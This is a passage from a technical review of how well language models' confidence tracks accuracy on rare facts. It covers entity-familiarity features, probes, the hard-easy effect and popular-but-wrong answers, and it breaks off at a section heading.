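| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| Share of answers with the high score | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.58 |
| Chance of being right when the predictor states 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.92 | 0.31 |
| Chance of being right when the predictor states 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.03 | 0.36 | 0.05 |
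| Mean prediction | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Overconfidence | 0 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.49 |
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.70 |

Knowing the new base accuracy would correct most of the overconfidence in the last column, but it would not restore the lost ranking. A test on rare facts has to report both overconfidence and AUROC, because a fall in accuracy alone doesn't show which column of the table applies.

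### Do scores fall as far as accuracy?

Models do respond to rarity. *TailNLG* (Draetta, Oliverio and colleagues, 2026) measured this with perplexity, which is high when a model assigns a text low probability. Perplexity is the reciprocal of the *n*-th root score described earlier, so a perplexity of 100 corresponds to a typical probability of 1 in 100 per token. In all six open models tested, which had 3 to 12 billion parameters, perplexity was higher for the names of obscure Wikidata entities than for the names of well-known ones. The test used the names alone, without any surrounding text.

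They then gave the models facts as subject, relation and object and asked for a short text stating them. The average perplexity of the text was again higher for obscure entities in five of the six models. For Llama 3.1 8B, it was 135 for obscure entities and 74 for well-known ones. Gemma 3 12B was the exception, with 456 for obscure entities and 797 for well-known ones.

This makes it less likely that scores stay the same as facts get rarer, but it can't show whether they fall far enough to match the fall in accuracy. The prompt contained the facts, so the models did not have to recall anything, and perplexity is not an estimate of the chance of being right. A model can assign a very low probability to the name of an obscure Turkish cartoonist and still give a wrong birth year for him with high probability.

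Testing whether scores track accuracy requires measuring both on the same answers. Ravikumar (2026), in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, comes close to doing this across levels of popularity. He asked four models, including Mistral Large and Claude Sonnet 4.6, to recommend items from three catalogues and state their confidence, then checked whether the items were in the catalogue. Between 97% and 99% of recommended films were, compared with only 39% to 51% of recommended toys, most of which are obscure products. Mean confidence stayed between 67% and 86% for every combination of model and catalogue, and it varied more between models than between catalogues. All four models were underconfident on films, and they were overconfident on toys by 24 to 43 percentage points.

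In the third catalogue, of local businesses, the share of real items was 86% to 88% for three of the models, about 10 to 13 points lower than for films. But all three were still underconfident, because their confidence on films had been so far below their accuracy.

These results call for caution for two reasons. Ravikumar suspects that the models rated the general quality of their recommendations instead of the chance that each item was in the catalogue. If so, a better prompt might produce scores that vary more. The accuracy figures also depend heavily on the method used to match titles. In a sample of recommended toys, a human annotator found 49% in the catalogue, while a matching rule common in this field accepted 94%, which would have made the same confidence look too low. Ravikumar used a language model as the judge for the main results, and its figure for the toys was within about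 one point of the annotator's.

Stated confidence also falls much less than accuracy as exam questions get harder. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on physics, chemistry and biology at high-school, college and expert level. When asked for an answer and a confidence together, Llama 3 70B got 60% of high-school physics questions right with an ECE of 0.284, and 35% of expert ones with an ECE of 0.470. If its confidence was too high in every bin, which is likely with so many errors, adding ECE to accuracy gives a mean confidence of about 88% on high-school questions and 82% on expert ones, a fall of about six points while accuracy fell by 25. For GPT-4o, accuracy fell by 29 points and confidence, estimated the same way, again fell by about six.

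Xu and colleagues got lower confidence scores by showing a model ten questions and asking how many it could answer, without having it answer them. On expert physics, this cut Llama's ECE from 0.470 to 0.167. On college biology, where Llama was right 90% of the time, it raised the ECE from 0.014 to 0.171, almost certainly because it made Llama underconfident. The new scores followed difficulty much more closely only for GPT-4o. For the other two models, the method mostly lowered all the scores, which improves calibration on hard questions but worsens it on easy ones.

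### The hard-easy pattern

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, May 2026) reported the broadest comparison so far, with 11 models and six sets of questions. Mean confidence was 88% and accuracy was 79%. The models were most overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest ones. On logic questions from the US law-school entrance test, GPT-4o was right 36% of the time with a mean confidence of 86%. On science trivia, OpenAI's o3 was right 98% of the time with a mean confidence of 83%.

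These tasks differ in much more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built LifeEval, a task in which they could vary difficulty alone. They tell the model an American's sex and current age. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the real probability for any guess. With a margin of one year, the models' mean confidence was 34.2% and the real probability was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, confidence was 80.5% and the real probability was 92.0%. Widening the margin from one year to 20 therefore raised the real probability by 82 points but confidence by only 46.

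For each additional point of difficulty, overconfidence rose by an average of 0.17 points in the five reasoning models and 0.73 points in the other six. In Claude Haiku 3 it rose by 0.996 points, so the model's confidence barely changed with the margin, even though the prompt stated it. Recalled data helped some reasoning models. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly used specific values from the life tables in about 71% of their responses. But Claude Sonnet 3.7 almost never did, yet its overconfidence rose by only 0.18 points per point of difficulty. So reasoning, or something that goes with it, probably makes confidence follow difficulty more closely.

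LifeEval shows that confidence can fall less than accuracy even when the prompt makes the difficulty clear. The size of this gap may be quite different for rare facts, because LifeEval tests probability estimation rather than recall, and a prompt about an obscure person doesn't indicate how hard the question is.

### How much of the pattern is statistical

Psychologists have known this pattern in people since the 1970s and call it the hard-easy effect. Michael and colleagues explain it as regression to the mean, in which confidence varies less than accuracy because it is a noisy signal of accuracy. This explanation doesn't require a special tendency toward overconfidence. Suppose someone fits the two-score predictor on equal numbers of right and wrong answers, as Ni and colleagues did with their probes. A high score then means a 0.75 probability that the answer is right, and a low score means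 0.125. The predictor is calibrated where the model is right half the time, as in the fitting data. Under label shift, it is underconfident by 0.19 where the model is right 80% of the time and overconfident by 0.19 where it is right 20% of the time.

Even an ideal judge shows the effect if someone else sorts the questions by a difficulty that the judge can't see. Drugowitsch, Moreno-Bote and Pouget (2014), in *Relation between Belief and Performance in Perceptual Decision Making*, simulated an observer who decides whether a cloud of dots is moving left or right. The share of dots that move together varies from trial to trial, and the observer knows only how often each level occurs. When no dots move together, the observer is right half the time by luck. But the dots' random movement always favors one direction, so the observer's confidence is above 50%. When the trials are sorted by difficulty,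 the observer looks overconfident on hard ones and underconfident on easy ones, even though its confidence is perfectly calibrated over all trials. *Bayesian inference with incomplete knowledge explains perceptual confidence* (2021) finds the same pattern, for the same reason, in a model of monkeys' decisions.

Sorting questions by page views has the same effect on a predictor as sorting trials by difficulty has on this observer. The predictor described earlier, which gave every question 0.74, was calibrated over its whole training set, but its estimate was 0.54 too high for questions about obscure people.

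Some of the hard-easy effect in the older research on people came from the way researchers measured it. Juslin and colleagues describe two problems. The first arises when researchers use the same answers to judge how hard a set of questions is and to compute overconfidence. Suppose people have a 75% chance of answering each question in two sets correctly, and report 75% confidence. If by luck they score 70% on one set and 80% on the other, they seem overconfident on a set that looks hard and underconfident on one that looks easy. The second problem is that random errors in reported confidence can only lower it near the top of the scale and only raise it near the bottom. In 17 of their own data sets, overconfidence fell by 0.63 points for each point that accuracy rose. After they corrected for both problems, the figure was 0.20, too small to distinguish from zero, though they warn that errors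 in the two corrections may add up.

The first of these problems affects neither LifeEval, which bases difficulty on life tables, nor a test that groups facts by page views. Slips at the ends of the scale could still slightly increase overconfidence on very rare facts, where the right score is close to zero.

Regression to the mean explains why overconfidence rises with difficulty, but it does not by itself make confidence too high on average. Across LifeEval, the five reasoning models had a mean confidence of 53.5% and a mean score of 54.2%, so their errors on hard and easy questions roughly cancelled out. The other six had a mean confidence of 66.5% and a mean score of 52.8%, so they were too confident on average, and their confidence also changed too little with difficulty.

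Average confidence can also exceed accuracy because of how the questions were chosen. Juslin and colleagues reviewed 130 sets of results from quizzes given to people. Mean confidence was 73% whether researchers had picked the questions or drawn them at random from a defined population, such as all German cities above a certain size. Accuracy was 64% on the picked questions and 72% on the random ones, so overconfidence was about 9 percentage points on the picked questions and 1 on the random ones. Harvey (1997) had concluded from earlier evidence that some overconfidence remains even with representative questions. The effect of question choice is harder to settle for language models because there is no agreed population of questions to draw from. PopQA is a random sample of certain Wikidata facts, and few users ask questions in those proportions.

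Overconfidence on rare facts can still harm a user who asks only about obscure people, because underestimates on questions about celebrities don't help them. The statistical account suggests that predictors might improve by using information about difficulty. The simulated observer could not see how hard a trial was, but a predictor has access to the question, including the name in it. If the model's activations indicate that a name is unfamiliar, the predictor can lower its score. How much this helps depends on how often the model has also learned the facts about people whose names it recognises.

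## Recognising a name without knowing the fact

Familiarity is a model's internal recognition of a name, whereas popularity is a property of text. A minor Polish footballer has the same number of page views whichever model someone asks about him, but one model may recognise his name more strongly than another because it trained on different text or can store more of it. Knowledge is narrower than either because it concerns a single fact, such as where he was born.

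In four kinds of case, familiarity and knowledge come apart, or at least become hard to match:

| Case | Familiarity | Has the model learned the fact? | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A famous person's obscure attribute, such as Angela Merkel's district of birth | High | Probably not | Wrong |
| A half-remembered name, such as a footballer whose club the model has learned but not his birth date | Middling | Depends on the question | Right for the club, wrong for the date |
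| An invented name that sounds real | Usually low | There is nothing to learn | Wrong |
| An obscure person whose name suggests a nationality | Low | No | Right, if the question is about nationality |

A predictor based only on familiarity scores Merkel's district too high and the guessable nationality too low. It does best on invented names. These are also the easiest names to build a test from, because any substantive answer about them is wrong.

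### Features that fire on known entities

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, searched Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google, for signs of familiarity with entities. They took almost 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and had the models complete sentences about each one's attributes. The attributes were birthplace, birth date and teams for a player, and country, population, elevation and coordinates for a city. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two attributes right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They discarded entities with exactly one right answer.

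They then recorded the activations at the last token of each name and passed them through a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions chosen from many thousands. Each direction, called a feature, has zero strength for most inputs and "fires" when its strength is above zero. Single features often have a recognisable meaning, which single neurons often lack.

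Ferrando and colleagues gave each feature a separation score, which is the share of known entities on which it fires minus the share of unknown ones. A feature that fires on 70% of known entities and 5% of unknown ones scores 0.65. For features that detect unknown entities, they reversed the subtraction. They computed the score separately for players, films, cities and songs, and chose the feature whose lowest score across the four was highest, so a feature that fires only on known basketball players would not be chosen. The best features came from the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, the known-entity feature fires on "Michael Jordan" and the film "12 Angry Men", and the unknown-entity feature fires on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

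As a check, they tested the models on 283 titles of songs released after the training data ended. The unknown-entity feature fired on 53% of the titles in Gemma 2 2B and 55% in Gemma 2 9B, while the known-entity feature fired on 6% and 22%. Songwriters reuse titles, so some of that 22% may be titles that appeared in the larger model's training data. In those cases, the model would have recognised the name, but any facts it had learned about it would belong to a different song.

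The last step was to change the features while the chat version of the model was answering. Adding the unknown-entity direction to the activations made Gemma 2 2B decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, compared with only some of them without the change. Adding the known-entity direction reduced refusals slightly and led the model to make up facts about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player it otherwise declined to answer about. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

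### What discarding the middle leaves untested

Suppose every entity has four attributes, and the model gets each one right with the same probability, independently of the others. The procedure discards entities for which the model gets exactly one attribute right. At a probability of 30%, which represents half-remembered entities, it discards 41% of them; the model gets no attributes right for 24% and two or more for 35%. The procedure discards only 17% of entities at a probability of 5%, and 8% at 70%. The remaining entities are therefore mostly clear cases, which any feature will separate better than it separates entities in general.

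Many lucky guesses are also excluded. If an obscure town's name suggests its country, the model may get the country right but the population, elevation and coordinates wrong, and a town with only one right answer is left out. Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge that guessing makes their labels less clean, and say they wanted a reasonable separation, not a perfect one. That is sensible for finding features, but a predictor in use also has to score half-remembered names.

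An entity can also count as "known" when the model gets most of its facts wrong. Films have six attributes in this data set, and a film counts as known even if the model gets only its genre and director right and its screenwriter, release date, duration and cast wrong. The known-entity feature could fire on every such film and get a perfect separation score, even though the model answered two thirds of the questions about them incorrectly.

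Ferrando and colleagues also looked for features that differ between right and wrong answers, this time reading the activations after the whole question, so the features can reflect the relation as well as the name. In the older Gemma 2B chat model, the best feature had an AUROC of 0.732. On ordinary text, it fires on passages about undisclosed or unexplained things, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation. But the wrong answers were to questions about both known and unknown entities, so part of the 0.732 may again reflect familiarity with the entity.

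### When a familiar name holds back "I don't know"

Anthropic's researchers traced a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model generated an apology for finding no record of him. A group of "can't answer" features is active by default in conversations with users, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen them. For Michael Jordan, known-entity features suppressed the "can't answer" features, and the model answered "basketball". Switching on the same known-entity features for Batkin made the model name a seemingly random sport.

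The same mechanism can fail on a familiar name. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he did not write. Some of the known-entity features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. It also declined, without any intervention, when asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher. Greater familiarity with Karpathy's name therefore led the model to give a wrong answer instead of declining. The evidence is a handful of prompts, though, and the interventions had to be much stronger than the features' ordinary values.

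Needing such strong interventions is a problem for the Gemma results too. Ferrando and colleagues added a vector about twice as long as the activations. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) reproduced the strong effect on refusals in Gemma 2 2B, then set the unknown-entity feature only to values it takes on real questions. This barely changed how often the model declined. They also copied the feature's value between paired questions about known and unknown entities, which transferred only a small fraction of the natural difference in refusals. The same kind of test did find an effect for a separate direction linked to refusing instructions, so the test is sensitive enough to detect an effect of that kind.

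A model answers more accurately when a question uses an entity's common name than when it uses a rare alias, although the fact is the same. In another experiment, Che and Li copied the known-entity feature's value for the common name into the question with the alias. This did not restore the lost accuracy, so the feature alone does not explain why the model finds the fact more easily under the common name.

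A predictor needs only a correlation, so it can use a familiarity feature that has little influence on the model's behaviour. The results matter more for anyone hoping to adjust such a feature so that a model declines to answer at the right times. Che and Li cite a 2026 replication on a Qwen model in which steering a single feature did not improve calibration.

### One score for everything about an entity

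*Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token* (Gottesman and Geva, 2024) predicts the share of questions about an entity that a model answers correctly, rather than sorting entities into two groups. Gottesman and Geva took 3,472 subjects from PopQA and generated an average of 5.3 questions about each. They give the model only the words "This document describes" followed by the entity's name. Their probe, KEEN, averages the activations at the name's last token over three layers, about three quarters of the way through the model, and turns a weighted sum of them into a number between 0 and 1. They fitted the weights to minimise the squared difference between that number and the model's accuracy on the entity.

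On subjects left out of its training data, KEEN's scores correlated with accuracy at 0.58 to 0.68 in six models, from GPT-2 XL to Llama 2 13B. Page views correlated at 0.25 to 0.32. This comparison somewhat understates how well page views predict accuracy, because a few celebrities have enormous numbers of them and this type of correlation measures how well a straight line fits. Gottesman and Geva report in a footnote that KEEN also beat the logarithm of page views. But in one test, on biographies written by Vicuna 13B, the two were almost equal. KEEN correlated with the share of true claims at 0.66, the logarithm of page views at 0.65 and raw page views at 0.37.

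KEEN may predict accuracy better than its correlations indicate, because accuracy measured on five questions is noisy. If a model's real accuracy on an entity is 30%, the measured accuracy has a standard error of about 20 percentage points, so even a perfect predictor would have a correlation well below 1. Unlike page views, the probe's scores can also reflect changes in a particular model. When Gottesman and Geva trained Llama 2 further on Wikipedia articles about certain entities, the scores for those entities rose, and the scores for others tended to fall. The extra training taught the model facts but also showed it the names again, so this result doesn't establish whether the probe detects knowledge of the facts or familiarity with the names.

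KEEN has the same limitation as page views for judging single answers. Its input doesn't include the question, so it gives every question about George Washington the same score. Pythia 12B, one of the models tested, answered 67% of 12 questions about him correctly. Suppose six of those questions concern common relations, which the model gets right 95% of the time, and the other six concern tail relations, which it gets right 39% of the time. The best single score would be 0.67, which is 0.28 too low for the common relations and 0.28 too high for the tail relations.

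It is calibrated only on average, like the constant score of 0.74 described earlier. Its AUROC among questions about Washington is 0.5. Its Brier score is 0.221, compared with 0.143 for a predictor that gives 0.95 and 0.39 to the two kinds of relation. The difference of 0.078 is grouping loss, the error that remains when questions with different true chances of success receive the same score. Training on more entities would not reduce this loss. A probe that reads the end of the question has the relation in its input, but it still has to learn which relations are rare.

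The gap between recognising a name and knowing a fact may be widest for famous entities. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compares how well models recognise entities' names and the years they were founded. For entities with articles in at most five language editions of Wikipedia, models recognised 30% of names and 26% of years. The gap was larger for more prominent entities, because recognition of names rose much faster with prominence. This fits the idea that models learn a fact only when text mentions that fact often enough, however often it mentions the entity. The models also often guessed at years, giving wrong answers to as many as 37% to 47% of these questions, compared with under 1% of questions about capitals.

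If this pattern is general, low familiarity with an obscure entity is a fairly good sign that the model lacks most facts about it. High familiarity is much weaker evidence that the model has learned a rarely stated fact about a famous entity.

### Famous, obscure and invented names in Bielik

*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) measured familiarity and accuracy on the same names. The July 2026 study tested four versions of Bielik, a family of Polish language models, with 1.5, 4.5, 7 and 11 billion parameters. For each of four categories (athletes, cities, writers and musicians), the data set has 42 famous names, 42 names of real but obscure entities, and 42 invented names that look Polish. The models were prompted to say in one sentence who or what each entity is.

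Brzezinka measured familiarity in two ways. One was an ordinary probe trained on labelled names. The other needed no labels and measured how widely activity was spread across a layer's neurons. One measure of spread is the sum of *p*ᵢ², where *p*ᵢ is neuron *i*'s share of the layer's total squared activation. The sum is 1/*n* when *n* neurons are equally active and the rest are inactive, so it is higher when activity is concentrated in fewer neurons. A second measure is the entropy of the same shares.

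The results for athletes depend on which groups the test compares:

| Comparison | AUROC of the better spread measure | AUROC of the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Famous and invented | 0.95 to 0.98 | 0.99 to 1.00 |
| Famous and real but obscure | 0.97 to 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Real but obscure and invented | 0.70 to 0.82 | 0.82 to 0.91 |

A test with only famous and invented names could not show whether the activations reflected familiarity or some oddity of invented strings. The models know next to nothing about either obscure or invented names, so a pure measure of familiarity should score close to 0.5 when comparing the two. The actual score is higher, which suggests that such oddities do play a part, although some of the excess comes from choosing the best layer afterwards, which gives AUROCs of about 0.7 even when the labels are shuffled. The separation between famous and obscure names is just as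 strong, and that comparison contains no invented strings, so it is good evidence that the signal is mostly familiarity. However, like the work on Gemma, it covers only the two ends of the popularity scale.

Familiarity could be read almost perfectly even from the smallest model, which could hardly answer the questions. Brzezinka sampled five answers about each famous athlete and had another language model judge them. The four models, from smallest to largest, got all five answers right for 0, 2, 10 and 19 of the 42 athletes. These counts were low partly because the judge was strict and also failed some answers that a length limit had cut short. Under a more lenient standard they were 6, 16, 24 and 33. The small models often identified the athlete correctly and then added false achievements, such as a world title that the footballer Robert Lewandowski never won. A predictor that scored these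 answers by familiarity would be badly overconfident on some of the best-known names in the test.

Among the 42 famous athletes, neither the probe nor the spread measures reliably separated those the model described correctly from those it didn't. In the eight comparisons with at least eight athletes in each group, the probe's AUROC ranged from 0.58 to 0.93. With so few names and a free choice of layer, fairly high values can arise by chance. The 0.93 came from the largest model, and Brzezinka treats it as a hint of a weak signal for correctness.

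Brzezinka concludes that agreement among the five sampled answers captures correctness where the spread measures fail, but the two were tested on different sets of athletes. Agreement had AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.87 for correctness in the three larger models, measured on all 126 athletes, of whom 84 are obscure or invented. The spread measures were tested on only the 42 famous ones. Separating Lewandowski from an invented player therefore counts towards the result for agreement but not the result for spread, so the two are not comparable.

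The Bielik models made almost no use of the signal. In 2,520 answers about athletes, two thirds of which concerned obscure or invented people, they declined twice and hedged once. The instruction to answer in one sentence may have discouraged them from declining, but Gemma 4 12B often declined when Brzezinka tested it with the same prompts. Gemma declined all five times for 28 of the 42 obscure athletes, 24 of the 42 invented ones and 7 of the 42 famous ones. It was fully correct about only 7 famous athletes, and for the remaining 28 it gave at least one answer but was not consistently right.

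### Why errors about familiar people look like recall

When a model wrongly completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago", the error reflects a real association, since Obama lived and worked there for years. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, separated such errors from guesses. They gave Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B 12,293 factual prompts each. For every wrong answer, they blocked the model's attention to the subject's name and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they classed the error as associated with the subject. About 16% of Llama's errors met this standard.

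Detection methods separated Llama's correct answers from its unassociated errors with AUROCs of about 0.86 to 0.93, and from its associated errors with AUROCs of only 0.48 to 0.69. The definition of associated errors probably explains part of this difference, because it selects wrong answers that depend on the name more than the average correct answer does. But activations at the name, which the definition doesn't use, were about as strong for associated errors as for correct answers. They were around 5% weaker for unassociated errors in the middle layers.

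Most associated errors are about popular subjects. When Cheang and colleagues divided the subjects into three groups by page views, 5% of Llama's answers in the lowest group were correct, 1% were associated errors and 94% were unassociated errors. In the highest group, the shares were 52%, 14% and 34%. Almost all errors about rare subjects are therefore unassociated, the kind that detectors seem to catch well.

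A predictor can rank answers fairly well overall using familiarity alone and still be useless to someone who asks only about obscure people. Suppose a score only distinguishes the highest group from the lowest. On equal numbers of questions from the two groups, its AUROC would be 0.79, because 52 of every 57 correct answers come from the highest group but only 48 of every 143 wrong ones do. Within either group, its AUROC would be 0.5, so it would do no better than chance at picking out the few correct answers about rare subjects.

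### False recognition in current models

Current models still claim to recognise some made-up names. In *When the Text Is Silent*, Wang and Song (October 2026) gave three models only a name, asked whether they recognised a specific real person, and told them not to guess. Claude Sonnet 5.5 claimed to recognise 5% of the made-up names, GPT-5.6 Luna 14.5% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 20%. Wang and Song excluded only names shared with well-known people, so some of these claims may refer to real people with little presence online.

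They also changed one letter in the names of 995 of the most-read people on Wikipedia. The models linked the altered name to the intended celebrity in 66% to 95% of cases. By contrast, Gemma 2 2B's unknown-entity feature fired on "Michael Joordan". Linking an altered name to the celebrity helps when a user mistypes it, but it could also make a model treat an obscure person with a similar name as familiar.

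The models recognised 93% to 99% of the 995 people when the names were spelled correctly. For the people they recognised, their answers matched Wikidata 91% to 93% of the time on occupation and 87% to 88% of the time on country of residence. The questions were easy, with only 16 occupation categories and six country categories. Some of the residence mismatches are not clear errors, because they involve internationally active people who live outside their country of birth or citizenship. Even so, a predictor that treated recognition as knowledge would be somewhat overconfident about the most famous people alive.

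Wang and Song also found that models guess gender from names. They gave the models short texts that contained a name but no other clue to the person's gender, and told them to answer only from the text. Claude Sonnet 5.5 still assigned a gender to about 17% of the made-up names, and Gemini 3.8 Flash to about 10%. For a real but obscure person, such a guess would often be right, even if the model had never seen the name.

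## Wrong answers that are popular and confident

A model that hasn't learned who directed a film usually names a director anyway, partly because it recognises the film's title. If models tend to replace obscure directors with famous ones, and assign the famous names high probabilities, then any predictor that relies on token probabilities will give high scores to wrong answers about rare facts.

### How a substitute gets a high probability

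Suppose a user asks who directed a little-known Italian film from the 1960s. The model has learned that the film is Italian and roughly when it was made, but not who directed it. The middle column below gives made-up probabilities for the first token of the model's answer.

| First token | Probability | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| "Federico" | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| "Michelangelo" | 0.15 | 0.06 |
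| "Luchino" | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 75 others, one of which begins the true director's name | 0.002 each | 0.00001 each |

Federico Fellini directed only a tiny share of the Italian films of that decade, so 0.60 is far too high an estimate of the chance that he directed this one. The model might still give that estimate because so much text about Italian cinema mentions him.

After "Federico", the rest of the name is almost fully determined. If the model gives the next two tokens, "Fell" and "ini", probabilities of 0.99 and 1, the product for the whole name is 0.594. The cube root, which adjusts for the answer's length, is 0.84. The two predictable tokens have raised the score from 0.60 without adding any evidence about the film. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also treats the first token as the point where a model selects one entity over others. A rare name gets a smaller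 boost. If the model had instead given 0.60 to "Marco", and then 0.5 and 0.8 to the two halves of an unusual surname, the score would be only 0.62.

Further training can raise the score without teaching the model anything about the film. Suppose the training doubles the gaps between the logits, the raw numbers the model converts into probabilities. This squares every probability and rescales the results to add up to 1, which gives the right-hand column. "Federico" now gets 0.92 and the full name about 0.97. The order of the candidates hasn't changed, but an answer that would have failed a 90% threshold now passes it.

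### Films, songs and basketball players

Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Popular but Wrong*, looked for this pattern in real errors. They asked ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters who directed 10,964 films, who performed 2,157 songs and in which cities 13,309 basketball players were born. They measured an entity's popularity by the number of Wikipedia language editions that cover it, and co-occurrence by the number of Wikipedia articles that mention both the subject and the answer. They measured confidence as the plain average of the answer's token probabilities, which would be 0.86 for the Fellini answer before the further training.

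ChatGPT got 94% of the films right with a mean confidence of 99%, 72% of the songs with 95%, and 35% of the birthplaces with 79%. Its accuracy fell by 59 points from films to birthplaces, but its confidence fell by only about 20.

The table covers only wrong answers. The correlations for birthplaces come from three models, because Ni and colleagues left out the three Qwen2.5 models, which got at most 8% of birthplaces right.

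| | Films | Songs | Birthplaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer more popular than the truth (open models) | 48–64% | 44–60% | 69–79% |
| Wrong answer co-occurs with the subject more than the truth does (open models) | 5–10% | 9–16% | 33–47% |
| Median language editions for ChatGPT: true answer, wrong answer | 21, 5 | 31.5, 39 | 75, 186 |
| Correlation of confidence with co-occurrence | 0.18 to 0.50 | 0.14 to 0.66 | −0.10 to 0.04 |
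| Correlation of confidence with the answer's popularity | −0.11 to 0.31 | −0.01 to 0.21 | −0.10 to 0.10 |
| Correlation of confidence with the subject's popularity | 0.05 to 0.06 | −0.01 to 0.11 | 0.16 to 0.17 |

For ChatGPT, roughly 40% to 70% of wrong answers were more popular than the correct answer, depending on the subject. For comparison, if you shuffled the correct answers among the questions, slightly less than half would be more popular than the answers they replaced. The open models' share on films and songs is close to that baseline, so their wrong answers look like ordinary directors and performers from the same pool, not unusually famous ones.

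Wrong answers clearly tend to be popular ones only for birthplaces. ChatGPT's 8,667 wrong birthplaces included only about 1,150 different cities, and the typical wrong city was much better known than the true one. Some of these answers may be less wrong than they look. For example, if the reference answer is Brooklyn, "New York" counts as both wrong and more popular than the truth.

In contrast, when ChatGPT named the wrong director for a film, its answer tended to be less famous than the true director. The median wrong director had articles in 5 languages, and the median true one had articles in 21. ChatGPT got more than nine in ten films right, so the 828 errors are unusual cases. A general preference for famous directors did not cause them.

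The correlations test the other half of the idea, that models are more confident in popular wrong answers. Ni and colleagues used partial rank correlations, which means they replaced each quantity with its rank, removed whatever the ranks of the other two popularity measures could predict, and correlated what was left. For films and songs, confidence in a wrong answer rose with co-occurrence in all six models. The link was strong for ChatGPT, at 0.50 and 0.66, but mostly between 0.14 and 0.27 for the open models. A correlation of 0.2 accounts for about 4% of the variation in ranks. The link didn't weaken with scale in Qwen2.5, where the correlation rose from 0.20 to 0.23 for films and from 0.22 to 0.24 for songs between the 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions.

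For birthplaces, co-occurrence barely predicted confidence. Ni and colleagues attribute this to sparse data, since ChatGPT's median wrong city appeared with the player in just one article. This is a problem for studying rare facts, because sparse co-occurrence is what makes a fact rare.

High co-occurrence is still a sign that an answer is right. When Llama 3 8B was asked who directed a film, the right names it gave appeared with the film in a median of 11 articles, and the wrong names in a median of zero. Ni and colleagues also use this difference to correct confidence scores.

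In the last row of the table, which is the most relevant to rare subjects, the correlation was positive in 14 of 15 cases but always weak. So with the other two measures held fixed, wrong answers about rarer subjects get only slightly lower confidence. This is close to label shift, under which wrong answers would get the same scores on rare and popular facts. The full drop in confidence is probably somewhat larger, because co-occurrence also tends to fall as subjects get rarer.

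### Multiple-choice options chosen for their popularity

*Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (Abdallah, Ali and colleagues, August 2026) reports a much stronger pattern. The study gave 22 open models multiple-choice questions with four options and took the probability of the chosen letter as confidence. The models were right 45% of the time when they chose an unpopular option, but only 3% of the time when they chose a very popular one. Their mean confidence stayed between 0.54 and 0.59 across all levels of popularity.

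Most of this collapse comes from how the researchers built the questions. The figures are for a version called the Popular Trap. GPT-4o proposed 20 wrong answers to each question, and the researchers kept the three most popular, each of which had to be more popular than the correct answer. They then divided each option's page views by those of the most popular option in the same question.

Suppose the wrong options have 100,000, 60,000 and 40,000 views and the correct one has 20,000. Their popularity scores are 1, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. The "very popular" group contains options that score above 0.7, so any model that picks from it on this question is wrong. The correct answer can enter that group only if it has more than 70% of the top option's views. Random guesses that fall in the group would also have an accuracy close to zero.

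A more detailed breakdown in the same paper doesn't show a steady fall either. Accuracy was 46% for unpopular choices, 57% for those in the middle and 4% for very popular ones. The design also guarantees another result. Five of the models first answered the questions without seeing options. On the questions they got right, 99.8% of their later errors in the trap went to an option more popular than the correct answer, because the trap contained no other kind of wrong option.

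Comparing different versions of the same questions is a fairer test. Average accuracy was 42.5% with randomly chosen wrong options, 43.8% in the trap and 43.3% when the wrong options were all less popular than the correct one. Many individual answers still changed between versions. Averaged over the four data sets, models got 16.4% of questions wrong in the trap but right in the version with unpopular wrong options. Since accuracy was 0.5 points higher in the trap, they must have got about 16.9% right in the trap but wrong in the other version. Abdallah and colleagues suggest that some very famous options are easy to rule out because they have little to do with the question.

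Stronger models lost accuracy in the trap, where the wrong options were popular. On 874 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 65.1% right with random wrong options, 58.7% in the trap and 67.3% with unpopular wrong options. For Gemini 2.5 Pro the figures were 62.8%, 55.4% and 64.6%. The researchers changed only the wrong options, so this is better evidence than any correlation that popular wrong answers attract models. They had only the letters these models chose, so they could not measure the models' confidence.

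Among the open models, confidence generally didn't rise with the popularity of the chosen option. On the largest data set, with 9,584 questions about entities, confidence and popularity were negatively correlated in 19 of the 22 models when the wrong options were random, and in 21 of them in the trap. This doesn't contradict Ni and colleagues, because they looked only at wrong answers and these correlations also include right ones.

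The study also sorts answers rather than questions by popularity, and an obscure subject can have a famous answer. The flat confidence therefore doesn't show how confidence changes as questions' subjects get rarer. The popular name is also already among the options, so the models don't have to come up with it.

### Where the true answer ranks

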